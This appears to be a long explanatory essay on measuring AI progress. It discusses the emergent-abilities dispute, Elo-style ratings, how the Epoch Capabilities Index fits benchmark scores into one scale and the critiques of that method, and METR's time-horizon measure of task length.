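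In real work, steps differ in difficulty, and an agent that notices its own mistakes can go back and fix them, which weakens the link between reliability on one step and success on the whole task. A model that learned to correct itself could improve greatly in the last two columns and hardly change in the first.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Much the same arithmetic was central to a dispute about language models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small models lack and larger ones have. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until they reached a certain size, and then suddenly did much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised programming tasks as examples. The idea alarmed safety researchers because a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

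*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) traced most of these jumps to how the tests were scored. If a sum has a five-digit answer and the test gives credit only when every digit is right, the expected score is roughly the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the fifth power. That chance can rise smoothly with model size while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. The formula treats the digits as independent, which they aren't, but it reproduced the shape of the published curves.

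Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 family, using sums of four-digit numbers and products of two-digit numbers. For longer answers, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. When they rescored the same answers by the number of wrong symbols, the improvement was steady. Larger test sets showed that even the small models beat chance, by margins too small for the original tests to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. By choosing a suitable metric, they could also produce sudden "abilities" in image-processing networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of any.

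Later work found that this explains many of the jumps but probably not all of them. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps in BIG-Bench. The statistic divides the overall gain by the typical gain between neighbouring models. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a value of 8.5, which is too low to count as emergent, even though the last step is 70 points.

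*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compares models by their pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next piece of text. Du and colleagues scored models partway through training on MMLU and on C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark. Besides accuracy, they used two continuous measures: the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of its probabilities. Both stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level and then began to improve, just as accuracy did.

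*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. When the models added numbers longer than those they had trained on, their results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure, the error on the worst-predicted symbol of the answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same moment.

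A continuous measure may still not be linear. Stretching an axis smoothly can't remove a break in a curve, but it can sharpen or flatten a bend, and with few models it is hard to tell a break from a bend. Only four sizes of GPT-3 were available for testing, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next. The turning point Du and colleagues found is therefore good evidence that something changes at a certain loss, but weaker evidence of how abruptly the underlying ability changes.

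The jump in accuracy may still be what matters to a user. A bank, for example, cannot use a sum with only four of its five digits right. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task, not only about the mathematics of the metric. The jumps that Schaeffer and colleagues explained were real changes in how often models got the whole answer right. But they were poor evidence of a sudden change inside the models, and anyone who had tracked the error on single digits would have had some warning.

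### Ratings based on winning odds

Chess seems to escape these problems, because its ratings have a precise meaning. They rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a strength S and sets the odds of A beating B at S_A to S_B. A player with twice the strength has twice the odds against every opponent, and a player with zero strength always loses. That is a true ratio scale. The Elo ratings used in chess are logarithms of these strengths:

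P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two players' ratings. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of about 64%, with a draw counting as half a win, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so the zero point is arbitrary, and a player with twice another's rating isn't twice as good. The model also assumes that players can be ranked in a single order, which fails in games where A tends to beat B, B beats C and C beats A.

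Researchers can rate AI models in this way by asking people which of two answers they prefer, or by treating each test question as an opponent. A student who gets 6 out of 10 questions right has odds of 3 to 2 of beating a question, and one who gets 4 out of 10 right has odds of 2 to 3, so the first has 2.25 times the strength of the second. The five models in the table have odds of 4, 9, 19, 39 and 79 to 1 of getting a single step right. In Elo terms, the four newer models gain 141, 130, 125 and 123 points on their predecessors. This gives a fourth history of the same models, in which progress is nearly steady.

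The ratios are real ratios of winning odds, but those odds depend on how sharply the contest separates the contestants. Lewis imagines that Alice is 10% more productive than Bob and that both apply for the same jobs. A recruiter who can detect a difference of 1% will choose Alice almost every time, while one who can detect only differences of 50% will choose her little more than half the time. Alice's odds might be 99 to 1 with the first recruiter and 11 to 9 with the second, even though she is 10% more productive than Bob in both cases.

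The difference between a player's odds of winning and their skill hardly matters in most chess, because being good at chess mostly consists of winning. It does matter at the extreme. The best chess programs now never lose to a human, so their odds are effectively infinite, yet few people would call them infinitely better players. They find stronger moves, but they win so reliably mainly because they don't make the clear mistakes that any human sometimes makes. Against one another they draw so often that organisers start the games from lopsided positions to get a result. Programming and medicine have no single opponent to beat, so outscoring a rival 999 times in 1,000 on a coding test doesn't show that a model is 999 times better at coding. The model may be better by a small margin that the test detects almost every time.

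### What survives the bending

If one model is better than another at some task, stretching or compressing the scale won't change their order, as long as the scale isn't reversed. Statements such as "no system could do this before 2026" need no units. But scores don't always establish which model is better. Vaintrob points out that some models solve fewer of FrontierMath's easier problems than another model does, but more of its hardest ones.

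We can also roughly compare some gaps without a unit of measurement. Lewis grants that Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and that the second gap is much larger. But it is hard to say whether the gap in democracy between China and Turkey is larger than the one between Turkey and Norway, or which of two countries is more democratic when they fall short in different ways.

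Larroulet Philippi gives a reason to take such rough knowledge seriously. The standard classification has no category between scales on which only the order is known and scales on which all the steps are equal, but researchers often know something in between. Suppose they know that no step on a scale is three or more times as large as any other. Then a rise of three steps is certainly bigger than a rise of one, although a rise of two might not be. If AI gained three steps one year and one step the next, progress on that scale slowed down. Establishing such a limit for a benchmark is hard, and Lewis would say that nobody has done it.

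Stevens tolerated breaking his own rule against averaging ordinal scores because doing so often leads to useful results. The statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, later objected to using his categories to decide which statistics are allowed. A trend in an ordinal score can still be worth examining, particularly if it predicts something else, but it can't settle whether capability itself is growing exponentially.

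Rates also pose no problem when the thing being measured has its own units. Anyone can plot growth in how much faster people finish a job with AI, how much profit an agent earns, or what share of 20-step jobs a model completes. Vaintrob is more comfortable with such measures, and Lewis likewise recommends breaking broad questions into specific ones. Each answer, however, covers only the quantity measured.

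The most hopeful comparison is with temperature, which also began without a trustworthy scale. Early thermometers relied on the expansion of a liquid, and different liquids gave different readings. NYU's lecture notes *Inventing Temperature* include a table from Hasok Chang's history of thermometry that compares three thermometers, all of which read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer reads 25, 50 and 75, the alcohol one reads 22, 44 and 70, and the water one reads 5, 26 and 57. A pot that warms steadily by the mercury thermometer therefore warms faster and faster by the water one. A water thermometer can even put two temperatures in the wrong order, because water shrinks slightly as it warms from 0 to 4 °C.

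No one could check which liquid expanded evenly without a thermometer already known to be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, the physicist Ernst Mach concluded that the question had no answer until people chose a standard. In Chang's more hopeful account, crude instruments made the idea of temperature more precise, which allowed better theories, which guided the design of better instruments, until the whole system was coherent. Physicists ended up with the Kelvin scale, which has a true zero and doesn't depend on any particular liquid.

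AI measurement could develop in the same way, with the advantage that researchers can reset a model and test it thousands of times without tiring it. Lewis is doubtful because early thermometers disagreed by moderate amounts, whereas measures of AI produce curves of different shapes, straight on one chart and exponential on another. Thermometer makers could also use the freezing and boiling points of water as fixed references while they improved their instruments. Benchmark designers choose tasks that separate current models, so the benchmarks keep changing along with the models they are supposed to measure.

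## Combining many benchmarks into one index

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so any single one shows progress for only a short time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one longer record. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), from a project by Epoch AI and researchers at Google DeepMind, introduced the method. The index links different benchmarks through the models tested on both, much as the Rosetta Stone helped scholars read Egyptian hieroglyphs by carrying the same text in Greek.

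### A table with gaps

The method starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most cells are empty, because few people run old, easy tests on new models or new, hard tests on old ones. The rows below come from Epoch AI's data for an early version of the index. OTIS Mock AIME's competition problems for school students are harder than GSM8K's word problems but much easier than FrontierMath's problems.

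| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | – | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | – | 87% | 25% |

Llama 2-70B and GPT-5 have no test in common here. But GPT-4 did better than Llama on the word problems, and GPT-5 did far better than GPT-4 on the competition problems, so GPT-5 is presumably well ahead of Llama. To work out how far ahead, the method needs a rule that turns scores into distances:

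score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point, so a steeper benchmark separates models of similar capability more clearly, but over a narrower range of capabilities.

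This is the Elo formula with a benchmark as the opponent, except that Elo has no slopes. Item response theory uses the same curve to compare students who sat different exams, but it normally uses each student's answer to each question. Ho and colleagues used each model's overall score on each benchmark because the individual answers aren't available for many benchmarks.

### Comparing models that share no test

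An invented example shows how benchmarks can be combined into one index. Model O took only an easy test and scored 27%. Model Q took only a hard test and scored 88%. Model P took both, scoring 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one.

Suppose both tests have a slope of 1. On the logistic curve, a score of 73% puts a model 1 unit above a test, 27% puts it 1 unit below, and 88% puts it 2 units above. P is therefore 1 unit above the easy test and 1 unit below the hard one, so the tests are 2 units apart. If the easy test is at 0, the hard test is at 2, O is at −1, and Q is at 4. Q is therefore 5 units above O, even though they never took the same test.

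Now suppose the hard test has a slope of 2. Each unit of capability then counts double on it, so P is only half a unit below the test and Q only 1 unit above.

| | Hard test has slope 1 | Hard test has slope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Position of O | −1 | −1 |
| Position of P | 1 | 1 |
| Position of the hard test | 2 | 1.5 |
| Position of Q | 4 | 2.5 |
| Gap from O to P | 2 | 2 |
| Gap from P to Q | 3 | 1.5 |

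If the three models came out a year apart, progress sped up in the first case and slowed down in the second, even though the same scores fit both cases perfectly.

Finding out which slope is right requires scores from more models that took both tests. Suppose a model R scores 88% on the easy test, which puts it at 2. R should then score 50% on the hard test if that test's slope is 1, and 73% if its slope is 2. In practice, a benchmark's slope is estimated from many such comparisons, which work best when models of different ability have middling scores on several of the same tests. If almost every model scores near zero on a new benchmark, the scores give very little information about its slope.

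Even perfect data would determine the slopes only relative to one another, because doubling every slope and halving every distance leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. Someone therefore has to choose the size of the unit.

### Fitting the real index

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* listed 59 benchmarks and 264 models in September 2026. Epoch AI runs 13 itself, takes results for 32 from outside leaderboards, and uses developer-reported scores for the other 14, which are mostly older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K.

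Before fitting, Epoch AI adjusts the scores so that 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means the best result possible. On a test with four options per question, 25% becomes 0 and 62.5% becomes 0.5. The adjustment also accounts for known errors in a test. The first version of FrontierMath's main set had an error rate of 43%, so a perfect model could score only about 57%, and a raw score of 25% becomes about 0.44.

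When a model has scores on the same benchmark at several effort settings, the index uses the highest. The index therefore reflects the model's best performance on each benchmark, even if no single setting achieves all of those scores. Using the best score also slightly favours models with more runs, because each run is another chance of a lucky result.

A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores in the table. In 2025 Ho and colleagues did this by least squares, which minimises the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, and the calculation took a few seconds. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current version, which is Bayesian. It begins with a wide range of possible values for every capability and difficulty and gives more weight to combinations that explain the scores well. This produces a distribution of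 plausible capabilities for each model. Epoch AI publishes the mean as the model's ECI, with an interval that contains 90% of the distribution.

The fit allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, so a result from an erratic benchmark moves a model's ECI less than a result from a consistent one. If a benchmark's scores typically scatter by 10 percentage points around an expected 50%, the formula reduces the scatter to 6 points around 90% and 2 points around 99%, where there is less room to vary.

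The fit also assumes that most slopes are broadly similar, and estimates from the data how much they differ. The fewer informative scores a benchmark has, the more the fit pulls its slope toward the typical value. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included in the index, because scores near the floor or ceiling provide little information about how capable the model is.

The fit doesn't use release dates or the amount of computing used in training, so any steady rise in the index over time comes from the scores and the formula, not from an assumption that newer models are better. However, the 90% intervals are calculated as if the formula were correct. They reflect how few and how noisy the scores are, but not the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape or that describing capability takes more than one number.

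The last step is to choose the units. Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the 2025 paper's raw units, those models scored 1.81 and 2.65, and the first GPT-4 scored 1.60, which converts to 125 on the index. The two reference models have no uncertainty intervals because their scores are fixed by choice, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The scale's zero is also arbitrary, so the scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

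### What a point is worth

An ECI value has a concrete meaning only when converted back into expected scores. Epoch AI gives the example of two equally difficult benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles).

| Expected result | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
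| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Near the middle of these curves, one more ECI point adds about 2 percentage points to a model's score on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI. Near the top, it adds almost nothing on either. Ten more ECI points multiply the odds (the score divided by its distance from 100%) by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI, whatever the model's starting score.

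Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Within a week Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that score. Under the formula, a model at 174 should score about 91% on WeirdML, compared with 87% for a model at 169, and less than half a percentage point higher on ARC-AGI. A five-point lead at the frontier therefore has to come almost entirely from harder benchmarks, which are also the newest and have the fewest results.

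### How well the index predicts scores

Ho and colleagues tested the method by hiding a tenth of the scores at a time and predicting them from the rest. The predictions accounted for 86% of the variation in the hidden scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. These figures come from the 2025 version, which covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, not from the current Bayesian fit.

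Some of that success is easy to achieve, because a model from 2025 will beat one from 2023 on almost anything, and nearly every model does better on GSM8K than on FrontierMath. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation within each benchmark, where differences in difficulty between benchmarks no longer help. An error of 10 points hardly matters when comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5, but it can easily exceed the difference between two rival models released in the same month.

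The prediction errors also had a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests geography from images. Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things, which fits the second dimension Epoch AI found in its benchmark data.

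A harder test of the index is to predict something it wasn't built from. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, was not part of the index in 2025. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between the index's capability scores and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60% of the models with known horizons. On the remaining 40%, the line accounted for 85% of the variation. When single benchmarks were used instead of the index, the median for the 18 with enough data was 62%. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, reached 75%, and FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models.

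The index thus predicted performance on long software tasks better than most single benchmarks did, without using METR's results. Epoch AI has since added METR's time horizons to the benchmarks in the index, so close agreement between the two measures is no longer independent support for either.

A high index value would also be misleading if developers trained their models to do well on famous tests. To check for this, Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities twice, once from benchmarks that leading developers report and once from benchmarks that they don't. The estimates from reported benchmarks were 0.12 raw units higher, equivalent to two or three months of progress. Splitting the benchmarks at random often produced a difference that large, so the result is consistent with no gaming. But it is an average over many models, and Epoch AI has some evidence that developers of open-weight models,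 which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. The index may therefore understate how far those models trail the leaders.

### A simpler average and a private index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, from an independent testing company, is a weighted average of benchmark scores. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led it with 65, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That score is not comparable to the ECI's 174.

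An average counts a gain from 50% to 55% on a test the same as a gain from 90% to 95%, although the second gain covers almost four times the distance on the logistic curve. The average also needs every model to take every test, so it could not have compared O with Q. Its maximum is 100, so progress on it must flatten as the tests saturate unless the company replaces them. If the company does replace them, old and new values no longer measure the same thing. Artificial Analysis moved to version 5 in October 2026.

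For choosing between current models, though, an average has the advantage that a customer can see the weights and recalculate with different ones. In the ECI, the statistical fit determines the weights, giving more influence to tests that separate models sharply and consistently, whether or not anyone cares about the tasks. A model's ECI can also change when Epoch AI adds results for other models, because the fit re-estimates everything together. These drawbacks are acceptable in exchange for a long historical record, but that record is of little use to a company buying software this month.

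Anthropic maintains its own version of the ECI, the AECI, and used it to evaluate its model Claude Mythos Preview. *Epoch AI*, an online summary of that work, describes an index built from about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. The method can estimate a model's capability from any subset of the tests, which is useful because Anthropic keeps adding new ones. According to a companion page, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the method also shows which benchmarks have become too easy to measure a model's capability well.

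AECI's weak point is that few results connect its public and private tests, so its values are not directly comparable with public ECI values, even though the numbers look alike. The models that took both kinds of test are in the same position as P in the invented case, and any peculiarity in their results shifts one whole set of tests relative to the other. Outsiders also can't check the private tests or see whether they favour the kinds of work that Anthropic's models do best.

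### Distances that depend on the curve

The most basic objection to the ECI is that the distances between its scores come from a logistic curve that Epoch AI chose rather than discovered. Lewis compares the index to IQ, where psychologists rank people by their test results and then assign numbers that form a bell curve. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because of this scoring, not because anyone measured the two steps to be equal. Likewise, the logistic curve makes raising a score from 98% to 99% count as much as raising it from 50% to 67%.

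Ho and colleagues chose an S-shaped logistic curve because it is simple and because benchmark scores generally follow this shape over time and as training computation grows. They also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The straight line predicted hidden scores just as well, accounting for 87% of the variation, compared with 86% for the logistic curve.

This supports using the index for ranking, but the distances depend on which curve is used. In the invented case with equal slopes, the gap from P to Q is 1.5 times the gap from O to P on the logistic curve and 1.3 times on the straight line. If Q had scored 98% instead of 88%, the ratios would be 2.4 and 1.5. The results differ most for scores close to the ceiling or floor, and the prediction test can't determine which curve is right.

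A further assumption is that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. This allows results from one test to be used to check distances measured on another. If each benchmark could have a curve of any rising shape, one could stretch or squeeze parts of the capability scale and change the curves to match, so the scores would determine only the order of the models. The success at predicting hidden scores suggests that a shared shape is roughly right, since very different curves would have caused larger errors. However, the average error of 10 points means the curves could still differ considerably in shape.

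Lewis accepts that swapping one reasonable curve for another mostly changes the fine detail. The models' ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with their rank order, so a chart of ranks looks much like a chart of the index. But this correlation gives little support to the distances between models' scores, because ranks contain no information about distance.

Epoch AI defends the scale as linear in the limited sense that, in theory, a 10-point rise should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it. It adds that other things people care about, such as the time horizon, need not be linear in ECI points. When the index launched, the time horizon roughly doubled with every 5 points. Lewis objects that no independent measure of impressiveness exists to test the first claim. A narrower claim is defensible. If the curve is right, equal steps in the ECI multiply the odds on any given benchmark by equal amounts,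 so a change of pace on the index is a change in how fast those odds improve.

### New tests for new models

The mix of tests in the index keeps changing because benchmark designers replace old tests with ones that distinguish between current models. Epoch AI's selection rules add to this change by favouring unsaturated benchmarks.

If AI progress slowed while designers built tests that distinguish ever smaller differences, scores on each new test would still rise from near 0% to near 100% within a year or two, and progress would look as fast as ever. The only sign of the slowdown would be that each new test covers a narrower range of capability than the last, which means its slope is steeper. The ECI can in principle detect this, but only if it estimates the slopes correctly. That ability is a strong reason to prefer it to a chart of saturating benchmarks.

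Lewis found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. Without regularisation, which limits extreme values in the fit, the ratio rose to about 2. In the invented case, treating a test with a slope of 2 as if it had a slope of 1 doubled the gap between P and Q. Likewise, if the fit underestimates how steep the newest tests are, it exaggerates the distances between the newest models. Epoch AI's current method estimates from the data how much slopes vary, which should reduce this error but can't remove it where data are sparse.

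Designers choose subjects as well as levels of difficulty. Many of the tests that appeared from 2024 onwards involve mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models do best. Adding these tests can tilt the index towards the strengths of the newest models, and Lewis suspects this contributed to the apparent acceleration in 2024.

Epoch AI's main protection is to fit old and new tests together, and it added older benchmarks to cover a wider range of difficulty. Ho and colleagues also refitted the index 100 times, each time dropping some benchmarks at random. The average rate of progress at the frontier barely changed, from 0.55 raw units a year to a median of 0.54 across the refits, so the long-run trend doesn't depend on a few tests. But every random selection came from the same pool, so this check can't detect a bias that most of the new tests share.

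### Thin coverage and crowded subjects

The 2025 fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have had 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths of them were missing. Lewis contrasts this with tests of human ability, which may have hundreds of questions that thousands of people have answered.

Missing scores distort the estimates most when few models have taken tests from both of two groups. If luck had raised P's score on the hard test from 27% to 38%, the fit would have rated that test half a unit easier and Q half a unit less capable, although Q had not changed. The same would happen to every other model that took only the hard test. In practice, more than one model usually links two groups of tests, and a Bayesian fit gives wider intervals where the links are weak. When Ho and colleagues also varied how many scores a model needed for inclusion, the general picture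 stayed the same, but lower minimums let in more models with implausibly high or low values.

The gaps are also not random, because a developer can publish only the results that make its model look good. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk and counters it by running tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which report scores whether or not the developer likes them. This works best for recent, prominent models. For the older tests that set the lower part of the scale, the index depends mostly on scores that developers chose to report.

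Ho and colleagues also concede that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Mathematics and programming make up roughly three in ten entries in the 2026 list, and a larger share of the recent, difficult ones. Other entries test chess puzzles, creative writing and long fiction. The index also depends on how finely the designers divide a subject, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves nearly doubles its weight. FrontierMath appears four times, as two sets of problems in two versions each, but if a model has results for both versions of a set, only the newer version counts.

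Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, on the same scale as its general index, the ECI. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on the mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an ECI of 160. The separate indexes help users who care about one of those subjects, and they show when a model's general score comes largely from strength in one subject. They can't help with subjects that have hardly any benchmarks. If a new model were much better than its predecessor at negotiating or managing people but no better at anything else, its ECI would be barely higher.

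## Measuring AI by the length of tasks it completes

METR rates AI models in hours of human work because an hour of work means much the same to everyone, unlike an ECI point, which has meaning only within the index. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks on which the model has a 50% success rate.

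### From timed people to a horizon

The method starts with a set of tasks that a computer can score, and the first set had 170. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* divides these into 66 single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, 97 software tasks that take between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven AI research problems that take at least eight hours. One of the longest software tasks is to write a program that processes payments in different currencies from different time zones and catches duplicates. According to Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph*, its specification is 3,000 words long, and experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to complete the task.

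METR pays people with relevant experience to do the tasks, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then gives the same tasks to each model and records how often the model succeeds. Finally, it fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success on a task of length t) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here σ is the same S-shaped logistic function as in the ECI, t is the human time, h is the model's horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and the expected success rate is 50%. Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. The main difference from the ECI is that this method measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, while the ECI infers difficulty from the models' scores.

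According to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), β averaged roughly 0.6 on the original tasks. Each doubling of a task's length then multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. With that slope, a model with a ten-hour horizon would have these success rates:

| Human time for the task | Expected success rate |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 98% |
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
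| 10 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 23% |
| 100 hours | 12% |

The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, and with this slope it is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. A flatter curve would make the gap much larger. If the slope β is below 0.25 for more than half of the models on a benchmark, METR considers the link between human time and success too weak for a horizon to be very informative.

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that the main problem with generative AI is reliability. The table supports him. By the same formula, a model with a ten-hour horizon would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about three minutes. METR publishes 80% horizons, which are shorter but have grown in much the same way. Measuring 99% horizons would be hard because, with a couple of hundred tasks, two or three faulty ones would spoil the measurement.

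### What a ten-hour horizon means

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, opens with a discussion of what it means for Claude Opus 4.5 to have a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That figure is how long people needed to complete the tasks, and the model itself may take far less or more time. People misread the measure so often that in January 2026 METR published a note by Thomas Kwa, one of the measure's inventors, to clarify its limitations.

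The 50% success rate is also an average over tasks. A model with a ten-hour horizon might always complete half of the ten-hour tasks and always fail the rest, or it might have a 50% chance of completing each one. Retrying would help only in the second case.

The model also cannot do half of all jobs that take ten hours. When METR applied the method to other benchmarks in mid-2025, the best models had horizons of around an hour or more on many tests of reasoning and programming, but only about two minutes on tests of operating a computer through its screen. Marcus doubts that a model with a 16-hour horizon could watch a two-hour film that nobody had seen before and discuss the plot sensibly. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) says that models could not reliably handle even fairly low-skilled computer work such as remote executive assistance. The best horizon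 at the time was about an hour, and much of an assistant's work consists of shorter tasks.

In a July note on ways to measure models, METR (2026) explains that if a model's horizon were stable across tasks, one could predict how the model would do on a new task without testing it on that task. Because horizons differ between benchmarks, such predictions work only for tasks similar to those METR tested.

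Even within software, how long a task takes depends on who does it. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times faster. A ten-hour task on METR's scale could therefore take one hour for the employee who normally does it.

### From one hour to 27

The original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR calculated that if this continued, within five years AI agents would be able to complete a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. Growth turned out to be faster than that from about 2024.

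The tasks soon became too easy. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The expanded set still had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported results on a harder set of tasks, adding some that would take people far longer and some that are more open-ended. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. Horizons doubled about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year, compared with slightly more than threefold at the old pace of doubling every seven months. Had the old pace continued from March 2025, the best horizon would now be about seven hours.

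METR's estimates of human time matter more as tasks get longer, because timing people becomes very expensive. Witkin reports that METR's testers earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour. At those rates, three people working on one 100-hour task would cost between $22,500 and $75,000, and some would probably give up before finishing.

The 27-hour result is not directly comparable with older results. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours on the earlier tasks. Doubling every 3.6 months from there would have given around 70 hours by November. The gap may exist because the earlier figure was too high, growth was slower for part of the year, or the new tasks give lower horizons for the same model. Early in 2026, Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, whose author works at METR, forecast that horizons would exceed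 100 hours by the end of the year. The 27-hour result is not a clear test of that forecast, for the same reasons.

Kinniment and colleagues also compared models directly with skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks, and the models usually matched or beat the people tested. A model can do this well and still fail half of all 27-hour tasks, because skilled people sometimes fail long tasks too.

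### Tasks that need judgement

The November report also includes work that a computer can't easily score. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers judged the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

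Models are also improving at this kind of work. METR rated evaluation designs from newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar", while those from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Evidently, a design can meet METR's minimum standard without being one its researchers would want to use. Two ratings a year apart can't show how fast models are improving. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

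The gap probably comes partly from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning works much better for programming and mathematics, where answers can be checked automatically, than for choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. METR's main measure also uses mostly tasks with checkable answers, so the horizon is longest on the type of task that is easiest to train for. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised models fell short on open-ended tasks.

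### How clean tasks affect the result

Witkin thinks even METR's programming tasks are too artificial to be very informative. He cites five differences from real work that METR itself listed: a computer scores the results, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, a single mistake seldom has serious consequences, and little changes unless the model changes it. METR also rated its longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness. In the original study, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues this should have been the main result.

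That figure shows that the horizon overstates what models can do, but it can't replace the horizon, because a success rate depends on how long the tasks are. A 30% success rate on long tasks could be better than 60% on short ones. Kwa and colleagues also found that models were improving at similar rates on the messier and cleaner tasks, so messiness seems to have lowered the level of performance much more than the rate of improvement. Real work inside AI companies is messier still, and models are improving there too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

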